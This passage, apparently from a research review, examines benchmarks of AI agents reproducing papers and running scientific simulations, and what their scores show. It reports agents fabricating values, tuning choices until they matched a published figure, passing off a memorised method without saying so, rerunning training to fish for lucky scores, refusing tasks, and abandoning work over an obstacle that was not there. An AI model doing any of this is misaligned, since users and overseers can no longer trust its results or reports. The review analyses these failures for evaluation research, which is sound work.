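The right answer also doesn't have to come from an earlier study. Some equations have an exact solution. For others, the makers of a benchmark can run the same simulator on a much finer grid, or have an expert set up the problem. Physical laws provide further checks. In the flask model, the remaining sugar and the sugar consumed by the bacteria must add up to the starting amount. An agent can use such checks without knowing the answer, which is seldom possible when it analyses a table of survey data. But passing these checks mainly shows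 that the simulator solved its equations accurately, and the equations may still be the wrong ones.

Computing time also matters more in simulation tasks. Trying a second statistical test on a small table takes seconds, whereas a second simulation can take hours. BixBench3's tasks are also slow, but their instructions fix most of the settings. In a simulation, the agent's choice of grid can change the computing time a thousandfold.

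*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes paper reproduction, data analysis and simulation automation as distinct kinds of research work, but they overlap because many papers report the results of simulations. An agent that reruns a paper's simulation script is doing a task like those in CORE-Bench. An agent that interprets the finished output is analysing data. An agent that gets the paper and the simulator but no script has to both rebuild the study and automate the simulation.

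In *WorldSolver* (2026), the agent has to write the simulator itself. Each of the 168 tasks, drawn from 61 computer graphics papers, requires it to turn a description of a physical phenomenon into a working solver. Many agents failed to submit a solver that ran within the time limit, and only some of the solvers that ran produced output that was both visually faithful and physically plausible.

### Choosing one setting: SimulCost

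The simplest case to study has no paper to reproduce and no data to analyse. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a working simulator and lets it choose one setting, such as the number of grid cells. The physical model and all other settings are fixed. The language model has to meet an accuracy requirement using as little computation as it can.

The main results cover 11 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. Cao and colleagues measure computation in arithmetic operations, using a formula for each simulator, so the measurement does not depend on the computer. For a twelfth simulator, a widely used plasma code, they measure running time instead and report the results separately.

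One of the simulators computes how heat travels along a rod. Its time step is

Δt = c × (Δx)² / (2α),

where Δx is the width of a grid cell, α measures how fast heat spreads in the material and c is a safety factor. The cost is the number of cells times the number of time steps. Doubling the number of cells halves Δx, which cuts the time step to a quarter and so requires four times as many steps. With twice the cells and four times the steps, the run costs eight times as much.

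Suppose simulating the rod takes 1,000 steps with 50 cells, and we want to know the heat flowing out of one end. The heat flows in this table are invented, but their error shrinks to a quarter each time the number of cells doubles, as it often does with such methods.

| Grid cells | Time steps | Cost | Heat flow | Change from the previous grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10.80 | – |
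| 100 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 10.20 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 16,000 | 3,200,000 | 10.05 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 64,000 | 25,600,000 | 10.01 | 0.04 |

If the user accepts a change of up to 0.2 in the result when the grid is doubled, 100 cells are enough. If the limit is 0.05, the agent needs 200 cells and eight times as much computation. Each doubling would multiply the computation by 16 for a flat plate and by 32 for a solid block.

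The table also shows why it is hard to improve on a plain scan, which starts with a coarse grid and refines it until the result settles. The runs with 50 and 100 cells together take 14% as much computation as the run with 200. A single run with 400 cells, chosen to be safe, takes seven times as much as the other three combined.

Cao and colleagues measure efficiency as a reference amount of computation divided by the amount the model used. For a first guess, the reference is the least computation that any adequate setting in the scan needed. A model that chose 400 cells when 100 were enough would succeed with an efficiency of 1/64, or about 0.016. When the model may try up to ten times, the reference is the total computation used by the scan.

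Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The models' first guesses succeeded in 45–62% of 2,643 tasks, with GPT-5 the best, and used two to six times as much computation as necessary. At the strictest accuracy level, success rates fell to 34–50%. With up to ten tries, the models succeeded in 66–81% of 2,304 tasks, and the strictest level was only slightly harder than the loosest. But they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan, which solved every task because the researchers had removed those it could not solve.

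Some models seem to have relied on remembered values. One setting, beta, controls how a solver treats sharp fronts such as shock waves. The best value was 1.0 in 87% of the tasks that varied it, but Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 in all 134 of its cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it in 117. Showing Claude examples of earlier runs improved its first guesses but made it worse at searching, apparently because it stayed close to the settings in the examples.

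A convergence test can also mislead a model. In one task, the solver improves an estimate of the temperatures in a plate until the remaining error falls below a threshold. The model chose such a loose threshold that the solver stopped after one iteration, when it had barely begun to improve the estimate. The test compared this result with one from a threshold ten times stricter. The difference was exactly zero, so the model accepted the result as converged.

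Cao and colleagues recommend that a model call a scanning program instead of choosing each value by reasoning. In the main test, the five models could only propose values and read the results, so they couldn't call one. A current agent with a terminal could write the scan in a few lines of code. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier. SimulCost is therefore better evidence about the numerical intuition of older models than about what an agent can do with a simulator today.

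### Setting up a fluid simulation: CFDLLMBench

In the main part of CFDLLMBench, the system has to write all the input files for OpenFOAM, a free program that simulates the flow of liquids and gases. A case typically needs six or seven files with 300 to 600 lines in total. Somasekharan and colleagues made 110 basic cases by varying 11 of the program's tutorials, and experts designed 16 harder ones.

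The best system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold called Foam-Agent, produced files that ran in 84% of the basic cases but gave an accurate result in only 34%. On the harder cases, the figures were 63% and 25%. In one harder case, the system built the wrong geometry even though the instructions gave the positions of two square obstacles in a stream.

The accuracy standard is not very strict. Somasekharan and colleagues divide the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared reference values and accept any result up to 10%. A solution that is 30% too high everywhere has an error of 0.3², or 9%, and passes.

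A smaller set of 24 tasks in the benchmark also tests convergence. The model writes a short solver in Python, and the benchmark checks whether the error falls as the grid and time step are refined. The best model met all the criteria on 14% of these tasks. The models tested are now at least two generations out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but newer models still produce code that runs and gives wrong results.

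### Published results from ten simulation environments: PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines simulation with reproducing papers. UniPat AI and Peking University created the benchmark, not the makers of PaperBench. It has 93 tasks, each from a different paper, in 12 research areas. Most concern chemistry, materials, antennas or devices that guide light, and a few concern biology or robots. The tasks run in ten software environments, including Ansys HFSS for antennas, Meep for light and Quantum ESPRESSO for the electrons in a material.

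A few tasks involve little simulation. One of the five biology tasks, on how pairs of genes interact, runs in ordinary Python.

The agent gets the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the installed software. It can see the published values, but not the experts' own solution or the rubric. One task concerns a grating made of thin layers, which reflects light strongly at certain wavelengths. The agent has to simulate the solid layers and four versions with slots of different widths, fit the resonances and record what happens when it refines the simulation. If it can't identify a resonance, it has to report that instead of filling in the paper's value.

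As in PaperBench, the submission must contain a script that runs everything, and the evaluators rerun it in a clean environment with the network switched off. Long simulations leave many result files behind, so without this step an agent could get credit for output from an earlier version of its model. The evaluators therefore have to repeat the computation, which can take a long time. For one task on a surface that scatters radio waves, the limit is 72 hours for the agent and 73 hours for checking.

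The rubrics contain 3,168 criteria. As in PaperBench, a task's score is a weighted average, but here a criterion can earn partial credit. Wu and colleagues count a paper as fully reproduced if its score is above 90%. They sort the criteria into three stages: modelling (the physical set-up and its parameters), execution (the runs and their convergence), and validation (the final analysis and whether the numbers support the paper's claim).

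The table shows seven of the ten configurations, with scores in percent.

| Model | Average score | Papers fully reproduced (of 93) | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1 | 13 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 12 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0 | 11 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1 | 9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
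| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5 | 7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2 | 7 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| HY3 | 27.5 | 2 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 |

For 71 of the 93 papers, no configuration fully reproduced the results. For half of the other 22, only one or two configurations succeeded.

The 90% threshold explains much of the gap between the average score of 59% and the full reproduction rate of 14%. The stage scores suggest that validation carries roughly two thirds of the weight. If so, an agent with full marks for modelling and execution would still need about 85% on validation to pass. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 passed.

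Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at scientific validation. But the validation criteria depend on all the earlier steps, so the scores don't show that checking results is a separate weakness. An agent that gets one length wrong in a model may lose a few modelling points and then have every final number fall outside its allowed range.

In a task on a smartphone with eight antennas, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 built the antennas in HFSS and completed the simulations. Opus 5 used more than half a million mesh elements for each version and documented that its solutions had converged. But in both reproductions the antennas failed to absorb power at the frequencies the paper reports, and the scores were 43.5% and 41.3%. Astra had entered one critical length as a reference value without using it in the geometry. A finer mesh could not have corrected this, because the simulator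 was already producing accurate results for an antenna with the wrong geometry.

Another task requires 39 simulations of a device that couples light from a fibre into a chip. Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation, because its device let through less than 5% of one polarisation in one of the main simulations. Kimi K3 had the best modelling score, but some of its output was not a number. Testing a single case before the full series would have exposed both problems early.

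Agents that took more turns did not reliably score higher, and the correlation between turns and score was −0.14. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns and Astra 349, and they scored nearly the same. In a sample of 200 attempts, running the simulations took more than half the time.

Scores also varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for materials science, averaged over all configurations. These two fields have only five and four tasks respectively, so the averages reflect those particular papers more than the fields.

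The order at the top is uncertain. Each configuration tried each paper only once, and the difference between 13 and 12 papers could easily be due to chance. Opus 5 did the 11 tasks that Fable 5.1 refused. GPT-5.6 Sol marked all the criteria that needed interpretation, including those for its own work, so marking errors could favour its own answers or those of another OpenAI model. Its fourth place doesn't suggest strong favouritism, but Astra leads Fable 5.1 by less than one point, so even small errors could change their order. Wu and colleagues tested the marking system on deliberately corrupted submissions. The test shows that the system can reject bad evidence, but doesn't measure how often it agrees with experts on real submissions.

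They also give no scores for human experts working from the paper alone. The people who built each task produced a working solution, so the simulations can be done within the limits. It is not known how many of the 93 papers an outside specialist could reproduce in the same time.

### Claims about materials: AutoMat

AutoMat, a materials-science benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is organised by claim rather than by paper, with 85 claims from ten papers. Some claims rest on quantum-mechanical calculations of a material's electrons or on simulations of moving atoms. Others are machine-learning results, so AutoMat is only partly a simulation benchmark.

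Huang and colleagues ran four general-purpose agents and one scaffold of their own. A language model with tools inspected each attempt, compared it with steps written by experts, and scored it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as success. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 53% of the claims, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 23%.

The materials that the agent received made a large difference:

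| Kind of task | What the agent gets besides the claim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce from the paper | The paper, sometimes with templates or examples | Near zero, except for Opus 4.6 |
| Reproduce from artifacts | The paper and essential code, trained models or data | 37–71% |
| Interpret artifacts | The paper and finished simulation output | 36–45% |

The first kind of task is hard because papers on quantum-mechanical calculations often leave out settings that specialists take for granted. The result on the third kind is more surprising, because the agent failed more than half of the time even though it did not have to run the original simulation.

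Huang and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 read the materials without running anything. It scored 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims and identified the expected result for 73 of the 85, but scored only 3.83 for finding the right parameters.

The most common failure was to leave out part of the procedure. In one task, the agent had to simulate an extra bromine ion moving through a crystal. It correctly noticed that the supplied files described a missing ion instead. It could have tried to build the right structure from the paper, but it gave up after less than nine minutes of the 72 hours allowed. In another task, the agent found that the file describing bromine atoms was version 1.4 and assumed that the files for caesium and lead were too. Those files did not exist in that version, so the agent concluded that nobody could run the calculation.

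In a third case, from machine learning, the agent reached the correct number by a faulty method. A paper reports that a model predicts the phases of alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 for temperatures between 1,250 and 1,450. The agent did not know which column held the temperature, so it tried several columns and ranges and kept the combination that came closest to the published figure. Its result was 0.8894, but it had used the wrong column. The judge noted the problem and still gave the attempt a 4, which counts as a success.

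Overall, the judge was slightly too strict. Experts also scored 40 attempts and counted 15 as successes, while the judge counted 13 of those 15 and no others. The difference in scores was largest for the tasks based on the paper alone, so agents may have done a little better on those than the table shows.

AutoMat's low scores are hard to compare with the 84% for materials science in PaperBenchX, because that figure includes partial credit, covers four papers and comes mostly from newer models. PaperBenchX's instructions also specify which conditions to simulate and what evidence to return, while AutoMat's agents had to work out more of this themselves.

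### Searching for new particles: Collider-Bench

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is based on work at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists look for new particles by counting collisions with certain features. To predict what a new particle would look like, they simulate the collisions it would cause and count how many would pass the search's selection rules. Physicists outside the collaboration that runs the detector often repeat this with public software, which only approximates the collaboration's internal programs.

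The benchmark has ten tasks from four published searches. The agent reads the paper, simulates the collisions and the detector's response, applies the selection rules and fills in a histogram of expected counts. The agent has two and a half hours and 128 processor cores.

If yₖ is the published count in bin k and ŷₖ is the agent's count, the error is

d = √( Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² ).

A d of 0 is a perfect match. A histogram of all zeros has a d of 1, and so does one in which every count is double the published count, such as 80, 40 and 20 instead of 40, 20 and 10. In both cases, each error is as large as the published count.

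An attempt succeeds if d is below 0.33, the worst result a physicist got when supervising Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. CFDLLMBench's standard is nearly the same, since 0.33² is about 11%.

Faroughy and colleagues gave six agents three attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average error below 0.33 on three of the ten tasks, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one. The other three, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4, did not get below 0.33 on any task.

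Agents were much better at the shape of the histogram than at the total. The expected count in a bin is roughly

size of the dataset × production rate × decay probability × share of simulated events that land in the bin.

The first three factors are the same for every bin, so a mistake in one of them changes the total but not the shape. On one task, Opus 4.7's average error was 0.04 for the shape and 11.3 for the counts. Its totals must have been about 12 times too high on average, although it had applied the selection rules almost perfectly. Agents made such mistakes when they looked up the production rate for the wrong mass or process, or mixed two conventions for the calculation. These mistakes would not have produced an error message, and Faroughy and colleagues suggest adding a separate tool that checks the rate.

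The comparison with the physicist is not quite fair to the agents. In the supervised runs, the physicist and Opus 4.7 compared their counts with the reference values, and the physicist judged whether a discrepancy came from the approximate detector model or from a mistake in the code. The agents worked without the reference values, which make it easy to spot and correct a total that is 12 times too high. A fairer baseline would be a physicist who had to submit the counts before seeing the published ones.

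Because a made-up histogram can also get a score, a language model checked how the agents got their numbers. It classified 87% of the 364 attempts as based on a real simulation and 6% as based on fabricated values, such as invented efficiencies or numbers typed in by hand. Haiku 4.5 produced most of the fabrications, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 almost always submitted results from a real simulation.

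An agent can run a genuine simulation and still submit numbers affected by an error it has already identified. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 found that its detector simulation treated an invisible particle as visible, and it corrected the error. The new run did not finish in time, so the submitted counts came from the old one.

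## Does a high score show scientific competence?

An agent that solves 95% of CORE-Bench Hard can rerun nearly every study in that set. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether a laboratory could hand the agent part of its work. To get from the score to that conclusion, they have to assume that:

- the tasks resemble real research work
- the score comes from ability and not from memory
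- an agent that succeeds on these tasks will also succeed on new work
- reproducing old results is a necessary step towards discovering new ones.

### Do the tasks resemble research?

Siegel and colleagues say that their tasks closely match the work researchers do, and that better scores will lead directly to more reproducible science. For example, authors could use a good agent to check their code before publication, and journal editors could use one to check submissions. The individual steps do seem to match researchers' work, since a person who reruns an old study also has to find the right version of a library.

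The choice of studies is less realistic. Benchmark makers need tasks that have a known answer and fit their budget, so they leave out or simplify much of what makes research slow.

| Benchmark | Long computations | Messy output | Unclear methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Leaves out code that runs for 45 minutes or more | Leaves out unlabelled results and results that vary a lot | Leaves out code without a README or a fairly simple command |
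| PaperBench | Leaves out papers that need several machines | – | Leaves out vague papers and adds authors' clarifications to the rest |
| DiscoveryBench | Leaves out forecasting, simulation and other slow analyses | Leaves out goals with more than one answer | Leaves out analyses that the makers could not redo |
| BixBench3 | Includes only analyses that fit into 24 hours | Fixes the name and columns of every file | Prescribes the method |

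Of these exclusions, untidy files seem to matter less than unclear methods and large computations. Alizadeh and colleagues found that good agents can already cope with untidy files. But most agents almost never succeeded on the AutoMat tasks that supplied only the paper, and BixBench3 scores were lowest on the largest datasets. A high score is therefore better evidence of competence on well-documented studies of moderate size than of competence in research generally.

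Task selection can also lower scores. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford University researchers, consists of computing tasks that scientists contribute from their own work. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and the first release in August 2026 included 70. Reviewers accepted a task only if, among other requirements, the best current AI systems could not already solve it easily.

Rejecting easy tasks can lower an agent's score even if its abilities stay the same. If scientists propose 100 tasks and an agent can do 60 of them, it scores 60%. If reviewers then reject 50 of those 60 as too easy, the agent can do only 10 of the remaining 50 and scores 20%. The share of scientists' computing work that agents can do could therefore be much higher than 30%, the best score on Terminal-Bench-Science.

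Zhang and colleagues built SciWorkBench, released in November 2026, because they think earlier benchmarks remove the judgement from research by supplying clean data and a set procedure. They compare it with six other benchmarks on five signs of realism, such as raw observations and decisions based on evidence. Only SciWorkBench meets all five, but Zhang and colleagues chose the criteria.

Their published example is also tidier than this comparison suggests. The agent has to explain why some ruthenium oxide catalysts last longer than others, a real scientific question, but it receives the measurements as sorted tables and chooses from five ready-made explanations. An audit of the data earns 20 of the 100 marks, including five for confirming that all 117 listed files are intact.

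### Ability or memory?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's answers or source material. The risk is growing for PaperBench, because its papers date from 2024 and the authors' code for almost all of them is online. Starace and colleagues thought that contamination probably did not affect the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but expected that it might affect later models. Blocking the authors' websites during a run does not help if the model was already trained on their contents.

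How much an agent gains from remembering the published work depends on the benchmark. In CORE-Bench the agent already has the code, so it would have to remember a particular number from the output. An agent that remembered the authors' code for a PaperBench paper could gain much more, since over half of the marks seem to be for code. In DiscoveryBench, remembering the finding is enough, because the judge marks only the final hypothesis.

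In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code was no worse at rerunning analyses from papers newer than its training data. This suggests that it didn't rely on having seen the papers in training, although the newer and older papers might differ in difficulty.

The best evidence on whether agents can invent a method comes from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a way to improve a language model that had already gone through its main training. The researchers compared the results with a published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after a correction for its slower training,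 and Fable 5 achieved none.

Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Astra did not report using an existing method, but it had searched the supplied code for "SDPO". It is also a stronger model than Sol, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only Astra's score and report could easily have credited it with a discovery.

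Memorising the method was not enough to match the original result, though. Astra still fell short of SDPO, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Fable 5.1 also seemed to have memorised the method, but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. This is only one method from one paper, but if PaperBench is similar, contamination would raise the marks for code more than the marks for results.

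### Hidden and refreshed tasks

Benchmark makers can replace old tasks with new ones. Siegel and colleagues planned for this by drawing on a public site that keeps growing, and the repaired version of CORE-Bench has ten new tasks. Makers can also keep some tasks secret, as Starace and colleagues do with a set of papers for internal use. A much higher score on the public papers than on secret ones of similar difficulty would be good evidence of contamination.

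If a benchmark's tasks are secret, outsiders such as Nicholas Carlini, who noticed the marking errors in CORE-Bench, can't check them for faults.

Another defence is to require a better answer than the one the agent may remember. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the program that came with a computer science paper, deletes the part that implements the paper's main idea, and asks the agent to write a better version. In a video-generation task, for example, the new code must take at most 96% of the time that the original code takes, with nearly the same image quality, so an agent that reproduced the original code from memory would fail.

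This protects against copying the original paper, but an agent might still have memorised a later paper that improved on it. Mang and colleagues also have more than 100 private tasks, which could help detect this.

### Scores on other research tasks

If success carries over to new work, agents that do well on the original benchmarks should also do well on research tasks that other people have designed. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests this, as do Terminal-Bench-Science, SciWorkBench and FrontierCS 2. It gives agents the question behind a published paper, some related literature and the raw data, but not the paper itself. In one task, agents use measurements of two black holes to work out which very light particles could exist.

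| Benchmark | Date (2026) | Tasks | What the score means | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchClawBench | June | 40 in ten fields | 50 means evidence as good as the paper's | 21.5 (Claude Code) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | August | 70 in the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering | Percentage of attempts that solve the task | 30.0 (Claude Opus 5) |
| FrontierCS 2 | October | 48 in computer science | Percentage of tasks on which the agent beats the authors' code | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
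| SciWorkBench | November | 98 in biology, chemistry, materials and physics | Average mark out of 100 | 57.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

These scores can't be compared because they measure different things and come from different models. A score of 57 on SciWorkBench includes partial credit for unfinished or partly wrong work, whereas FrontierCS 2 gives no credit for a nearly correct patch.

A better test of carry-over is to see whether the same models do well everywhere. Four models took three of the tests:

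| Model | BixBench3 (%) | SciWorkBench (of 100) | Terminal-Bench-Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0 | 57.4 | 22.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46 | 43 to 56, by field | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.6 | 57.3 | 30.0 |

On BixBench3, Kimi K3 almost tied with Sol and beat Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Sol solved three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 did, and Opus 5 solved four times as many. Opus 5 lost marks on BixBench3 mainly for renaming columns, but that doesn't explain why Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 fell so far behind Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science.

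One possible reason is that BixBench3's detailed instructions let a weaker model follow a method it could not have worked out itself. The screening of Terminal-Bench-Science may also have contributed. If reviewers tested proposed tasks on older models such as Opus 4.8, they would have removed the ones those models could solve. Either way, someone who had seen only the BixBench3 scores would have badly misjudged how these models compare on Terminal-Bench-Science.

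ResearchClawBench is the hardest of the four to interpret. Taking the best of seven agents' scores on each task raised the average only from 21.5 to 24.6, so the agents seem to have had much the same weaknesses. The most common failures were using a different experimental procedure from the paper's, giving evidence that did not match, and leaving out the central scientific step. Since the rubrics are built around the hidden paper, an agent that used a different but sound procedure may also have lost marks. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones might do considerably better.

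The agents tested on SciWorkBench often knew the relevant science but applied a procedure that did not suit the data. They also checked whether their code ran and their files existed more often than they checked whether the result made sense. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.07 points higher than Opus 5, and Sol also graded the agents' work. Zhang and colleagues hid the agents' names from Sol, but it might still have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

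### Beating the authors' code

FrontierCS 2 gives the most favourable picture of what agents can do. Each agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit any number of versions and gets a score for each, but the final version must beat the authors' code on every measure in a hidden set of tests. Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks. The other 11 agents together passed four of the remaining 20, leaving 16 that no agent passed.

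Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the leaderboard covered 20 models by December. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had each passed 26 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had passed 24, and GPT-6 Astra had passed 22. No other model had passed more than 11.

Some of the winning code contained a new idea. One task concerns a method that lets a user look up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. The authors' version includes a check value for each part of the database in every reply. The user needs only one of these, but asking for it would reveal the previous lookup. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the check values with two checksums, a technique that some storage systems use to recover data from failed disks. According to Faisal, this made lookups 27% smaller.

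The benchmark's scores did not reveal this idea, and Mang and colleagues found it only by reading the code. GPT-6.1 Sol saved far less data but scored slightly higher. The pass rule can also be harsh. In the video task, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster than the authors' on every clip and more accurate on average, but it failed because of the image quality in two clips.

Beating published code is impressive, but it covers only part of a researcher's job. The original researchers had already chosen the problem and built the system around it, and the agent knows which part to rewrite. The agent also gets a score after each attempt, so it can tell whether it is making progress. Researchers seldom get such reliable feedback, especially outside computer science.

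Tests of ordinary office work are less common. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to favour easily graded work, and that companies sometimes train models for the tests.

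### Does discovery depend on reproduction?

Siegel and colleagues argue that agents must be able to reproduce existing results before they can automate research, because reproduction is easier than new research and new research often needs an earlier result as a baseline. If they are right, an agent that fails at reproduction can't yet do research. Even then, a high score would not show that an agent can make discoveries, because the agent may still lack other abilities that research requires.

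AI's recent results in mathematics look like a counterexample, but a proof doesn't rest on an earlier experiment that someone has to rerun. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer could check every step of the proof. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing problems and scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

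These results don't refute the claim, because by then the best agents could also rerun most studies. A counterexample would be a system that makes discoveries but can't reproduce published work. But the results do weaken the argument about baselines, at least for mathematics.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer can be hard when the proof is not in a form that a computer can verify. In an experiment called First Proof, described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, referees assessed AI systems' answers to research problems. The systems solved several problems, but other answers were wrong. Some answers gave many citations for routine steps and less detail for the most difficult ones. One of the main findings was that checking the answers took a lot of human attention.

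The claim fits empirical science better. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a new sugar makes bacteria grow faster than the old one did. A proof can't settle this, so the researcher has to compare the new growth rates with the earlier ones. If the old analysis no longer reproduces those earlier rates, the researcher can't tell whether a difference comes from the new sugar or from a change in the analysis.

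However, the researcher could also grow the bacteria on the old sugar again, without running anyone's script. Biologists made discoveries long before there was code to rerun, and a laboratory with a new instrument may have no earlier analysis to repeat. Empirical science doesn't strictly require the skill that CORE-Bench tests, which is rerunning existing code, although being able to reproduce a known result is an important check on new work.

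### Good engineering and poor research

The best evidence that reproducing research is not enough to show scientific competence comes from a team that includes three of CORE-Bench's creators. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent could not have seen the findings in training or found them online. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional credit for GPUs and web access. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission.

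The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then rejected them after tests on small artificial or hand-made datasets. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget for model fees unspent. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

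The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model and scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. Epoch's experiment with SDPO fits this pattern. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints".

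Kirgis and colleagues tested models that have since been overtaken. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones and more papers.

### What a score can justify in a safety framework

Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench partly as a measure for AI companies' safety frameworks, the rules companies use to decide which safeguards more capable models need. They suggested using it to measure model autonomy in OpenAI's framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's, and machine-learning research in Google DeepMind's. They worried that a model able to reproduce and then improve on the latest research might speed up AI development so much that people would have too little time to assess the risks.

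OpenAI was still reporting PaperBench results for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Outside evaluators of AI models, such as METR, now provide other evidence. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it uses to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, but also had the right to review and approve the published account. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

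A low PaperBench score is weak evidence that a model is safe. The model may have stopped early or had an unsuitable scaffold, as o1 did in its first test. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company would have to try hard to get the best possible performance from it, with good tools and plenty of time.

A high score would justify closer testing and perhaps precautions in the meantime. Starace and colleagues say a model that does well on PaperBench would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended research. The later experiments suggest this may be too generous, because an agent can be good at engineering and still do poor research. Contamination could also inflate the score. For a company deciding whether to add safeguards, an inflated score is less dangerous than one lowered by a poor scaffold, because the first leads to unnecessary caution while the second can hide a real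 risk.

But a model can speed up AI development without being a good researcher. If people choose the questions and an agent builds and runs the experiments in a tenth of the time, research could go much faster even though the agent would fail Kirgis and colleagues' test. PaperBench measures that kind of engineering fairly directly, but not how much time the agent saves, which depends on how long people spend on engineering and how carefully they have to check the agent's work.
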